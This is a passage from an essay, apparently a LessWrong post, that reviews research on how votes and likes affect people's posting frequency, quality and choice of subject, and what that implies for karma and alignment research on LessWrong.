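The full model described about 70 percent of the Instagram users better than a model without learning. Instagram users waited about 18 percent less between posts when their recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums the difference was 8 to 18 percent. Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and got either 0 to 9 or 10 to 19 likes on each. People waited 10.9 percent longer between posts when likes were scarce, so likes seem to cause at least some of the effect.

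But some of this is habit. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Georgia Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users. A model that combined reward learning with a tendency to keep posting at the same pace fit the data better. Frequent posters relied more on habit.

Writing a LessWrong post takes far longer than posting a meme, so experiments on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, are probably a better guide. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions and compared the people who had asked them with a control group, 22,856 people in all. Within four weeks, 28.8 percent of the people whose questions were upvoted had asked another question, compared with 27.1 percent of the control group, and 18.4 percent had answered somebody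 else's question, compared with 16.3 percent. In *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, Jiang (2025) upvoted answers instead, in an experiment with 12,182 people. One upvote made the recipient about 15 percent more likely to write another answer, and the difference lasted at least four months.

The results on Reddit conflict. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, researchers gave Reddit Gold, a paid award, to 905 users' posts at random, and the recipients then posted more often and at greater length. But in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied 2,442 posts and comments and found no increase in activity in the 12 hours after an award. Activity fell after one type of award, from a bot that said the recipient had won a lottery, but this may be chance because they did not correct for making many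 comparisons.

Wachs and colleagues also found that a second upvote added nothing to the effect of the first. Complaints about LessWrong votes are usually about the difference between 40 points and 400. If authors mainly want a sign that somebody liked the post, 40 points should encourage them about as much as 400. But in the meme experiment, getting 10 to 19 likes made people post faster than getting 0 to 9. Only some people in the lower group got no likes on a given post, so larger totals probably matter a bit.

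### Whether votes improve the work

In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014), Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec examined 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites, including CNN and Breitbart. They trained a model to predict, from a comment's wording alone, what share of its votes would be upvotes. Then they paired people who had similar histories and had just written comments of equal predicted quality. Readers had liked one person's comment but not the other's. The researchers compared the next three comments by each person.

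The people whose comments had gone down badly wrote worse ones afterwards. The people whose comments had gone down well didn't clearly improve. Both groups posted more often than before, by about 30 percent after a bad reception and 20 percent after a good one, while people who got no votes slowed down by about 15 percent. (The paper's abstract says that positive feedback doesn't encourage people to write more, which is hard to square with the 20 percent.)

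The pairs may not have been as similar as they looked. The model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual votes, at 0.22, so a comment that readers disliked may often have been worse in ways the model couldn't detect. Its author might then have written worse comments later regardless of the votes. If the result carries over to LessWrong, the 15 percent is probably the most relevant figure, because a technical follow-up there is more likely to be ignored than downvoted.

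Upvotes probably get people to write more but do little for how well they write. Jiang measured the quality of later answers and found that it stayed about the same after an upvote. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) reports that quality improved, but it measures quality by score. It used 11 million Reddit posts to compare people whose posts were highly upvoted with similar people whose posts had done less well, and found that the upvoted group's later posts scored 57 percent higher than they otherwise would have. Those scores could also have risen because readers now recognized the author's name.

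### Choice of subject

The most direct study of subject choice is by Adelani, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Community Feedback Effect on Topic Choice in Social Media*. They followed about 7,000 active users on each of Reddit and Twitter for the first half of 2016 and modeled whether each person's next post would be on the same topic as the last:

P(same topic) = S(author + trend + α × feedback)

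S is a function that turns any number into a probability. "Author" covers the person's usual interests, and "trend" covers outside events, such as an election that gets people talking about politics. Feedback is how a post did compared with the same person's other posts, measured by comments on Reddit and retweets on Twitter. Each person has their own α, which is how strongly they react to feedback.

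About 33 percent of the Reddit users and 14 percent of the Twitter users were more likely to stay on a topic after a better response, and hardly anyone was less likely to. But the effect was small even among the people who reacted. In the model, a post that did better than 99 percent of its author's posts raised the median person's chance of staying on topic by 2 percentage points on Reddit and 6 on Twitter, compared with a typical post. Reddit users stayed on topic 68 percent of the time overall, so a post that successful would raise a typical user's rate to about 70 percent. Adding feedback to the model improved its predictions by less than 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 16 for adding a person's interests.

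The remaining users may have reacted too weakly for the study to detect, since the average Reddit user in it had only 111 posts. The study was also observational, and *The Emergence of Threads* (2024) reported the opposite pattern on Instagram and Threads, where people whose posts got more likes were slightly more likely to change the subject. But that was a simple comparison of posts, and Adelani and colleagues did much more to separate the effect of feedback from the effects of people's interests and the news.

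Experiments have had mixed results on whether people repeat what earned them votes or awards. Reddit Gold made recipients' later posts more similar to the one that had won the award. Jiang's upvotes on answers led people to write more answers but not more questions, which looks like people repeating what was rewarded. However, when Wachs and colleagues upvoted questions, answers increased more than questions did. Oda and colleagues told some recipients that they had won an award for clear logic, and others that it was for empathy or moral integrity. The stated reasons did not detectably change the language of recipients' later posts in the intended direction, but each group in this test had only 50 to 68 people. In the study by Lambert and colleagues, highly upvoted authors' later posts were very slightly less similar to the post that had done well, by 0.34 percent on a measure of how much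 two texts differ.

None of these studies can distinguish a new framing from follow-up work. Adelani and colleagues treated each subreddit as a topic, so an author who switched from testing alignment ideas to proposing them would have counted as staying on topic. Staying on topic could even favor follow-up work, because an author whose framing does well and who keeps writing about the subject will often extend, test or defend that framing, as Wentworth did with natural abstraction and TurnTrout did with reward.

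### The week when votes paid cash

LessWrong once ran something close to an experiment on whether votes change what authors write. On April 1, 2022, *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)* announced that the site would pay users a dollar for each token they earned from other people's votes. The payments were real, although the scheme looked like a joke and its name is a pun on Goodhart's law, and the team extended it to a week.

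One of the top earners explained their strategy in *How I Got So Much GHT*. The author needed the money to offset a donation they had promised, and decided to write about things they knew well, mostly their software engineering job. Each post took an hour or two. The author avoided controversial subjects. They also avoided specialist ones, including AI safety, because people probably don't upvote what they don't understand.

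So at least one LessWrong author changed subject to get votes, and moved away from alignment altogether. This fits the audience explanation better than a taste for novelty, since the author expected these posts to be less novel than usual. But the author made the change only when cash was involved. They said they wouldn't normally have thought these posts worth the effort, and looked forward to the site going back to normal, so ordinary karma evidently hadn't been enough.

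Some other users finished drafts that had sat for months, while others commented less because they didn't want to seem to be after the money. One reader was overwhelmed by how much brilliant writing appeared, and another thought the scheme had produced a lot of bad posts. The organizer expected that permanently paying for votes would make the site's culture worse.

The top earner did learn one lasting lesson from karma, to post more readily and edit less. If many authors learn the same from their scores, karma could reduce careful work of every kind, even if none of them changes subject.

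### What authors say about effort

Two of the authors mentioned earlier have compared their scores with the work behind them, and their fuller lists look like this:

| | Effort | Karma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First author | About a month of full-time work for both posts | 36, 71 |
| First author | A few hours each | 57, 60, 121 |
| Second author | High | 2, 44, 57, 241, 295, 336 |
| Second author | Medium | 50, 299 |
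| Second author | Low | 163 |

The first author's two long posts were about social status. By the author's estimate, the three quick posts took roughly a twentieth as much work as the long ones. They got 238 points in total, compared with 107 for the long posts, so they earned about 45 times as much karma per hour. The author said this was normal but kept doing month-long projects, because those are how a long-term research agenda makes progress. The author thought it was better to judge a post by whether it advances such a project and whether the author's former self would have learned a lot from it. The author was proud of several posts with very low karma.

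This is a clear case of someone who knows what karma rewards and mostly ignores it. The same author could list ways to get more of it, such as a clickbait title, a position in whatever argument is currently raging, or no mention of AI, which the front page penalizes by default. (Authors who do chase karma are less likely to say so in public, and those who gave up on long projects may have left the site.)

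For the second author, effort hardly predicts karma. Three of this author's four highest-scoring posts in the table took a lot of work, but so did the one that got 2 points. The 2-point post was about creative writing with language models, and the author knew when posting it that it might interest nobody else. A couple of people later said they had found it useful. The three high-effort successes were written with LessWrong's readers in mind, which suggests that authors can also respond to votes by keeping the subject and changing the presentation. For follow-up work, that would mostly be an improvement.

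These reports are about effort, though, and follow-up work doesn't always take more effort than a new framing. Rerunning somebody's published code with one setting changed may take an afternoon, while a framing can take months to get right. One of the second author's laborious posts that did well, with 336 points, summarized somebody else's book, which is closer to follow-up work than to a new framing. If LessWrong rewards quick posts, that hurts slow framings as much as slow replications.

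### Rewards outside karma

The inconclusive literature reviews that usually get 40 to 70 points are follow-up work by most definitions, and people often ask their author for more. The author assumes that the boring posts nobody comments on helped build the reputation that brings in these requests. If so, karma understates how much the reviews benefit the author, because a reader can vote for a review only once, even if they remember it and hire its author two years later.

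Another commenter made a similar point about lemonhope's satire, in which the hunter who brings back the target's head gets only 40 points. The commenter said that if the head is a piece of code that does something impressive, it might also get the hunter a job.

Alignment researchers can earn a job, a grant, a published paper or a good reputation among the few people who work on the same problem, and any of these is probably worth more to them than a few hundred points. The Google DeepMind researchers who posted about Gated Sparse Autoencoders had salaries and got a paper out of the work, however LessWrong users voted on the post. Jiang cites a similar finding about programmers. Xu and colleagues studied 1,301 very active Stack Overflow users whom the site had invited to apply for jobs, and found that they contributed partly to improve their career prospects.

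But outside rewards don't necessarily favor follow-up work. Someone who coins a term gets a mention whenever another researcher uses it, and an original post's lead over its follow-up was sometimes larger in links from other LessWrong posts than in karma. Employers and funders may also prefer applicants with their own research agenda. In a discussion of alignment grants, one researcher wanted funders to put less weight on having an agenda and to judge people's thinking over at least a year of light mentorship.

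Karma is also partly tied to these other rewards. When the first author called karma meaningless internet points, somebody replied that it strongly affects how many people read a post, which probably matters to the author. A researcher can't build a reputation with people who never saw the work. Established authors can reach those people in other ways, such as sending them a draft, so they can safely ignore their scores.

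### Newcomers

People who are new to alignment usually have no publications in the field and know few researchers, so their first posts' scores may be their only sign of whether the work is good. They may also be short of time. A staff member at one large funder said that most of its grants for people moving into the field last less than a year. Someone with eight months of funding could reasonably worry about spending two of them on a replication that gets 12 points. Nobody seems to have asked funders or employers how much attention they pay to karma, but newcomers may chase it even if both ignore it.

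Most of the research suggests that newcomers respond more strongly to feedback. The upvotes in Jiang's study had the largest effect on people with low to moderate reputation or experience, and Reddit Gold had the largest effect on newer members. Lambert and colleagues found that after a post did well, newer Reddit users wrote later posts that were more similar to it than established users did. In the meme experiment, people with many Instagram followers reacted less to likes. The exception is the experiment by Wachs and colleagues, in which first-time posters made up 30 percent of the sample and reacted no differently from anyone else.

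Votes could also change what a site publishes by changing who stays. *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are* (2014) found that Reddit users who got more replies in a subreddit were more likely to return to it. Suppose people who write framings get encouragement and people who write follow-ups get none, and that encouragement raises the chance of another post by 6.3 percent, as it did for questions on Stack Overflow. After three rounds, the share still posting would be about 20 percent higher among framing writers than among follow-up writers (1.063³ ≈ 1.20), even if nobody switched from one kind of work to the other. The real difference is probably smaller, because most follow-ups get at least a few votes.

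A reply may do more than points to keep such an author. Wachs and colleagues estimated that a substantial part of an upvote's effect on whether askers went on to answer others' questions was indirect. The upvote made a question more visible, someone answered it, and the asker then became more likely to help others. The closest equivalent to an answer on LessWrong is a useful comment, and new authors who write technical follow-ups have the fewest colleagues they can ask for one.
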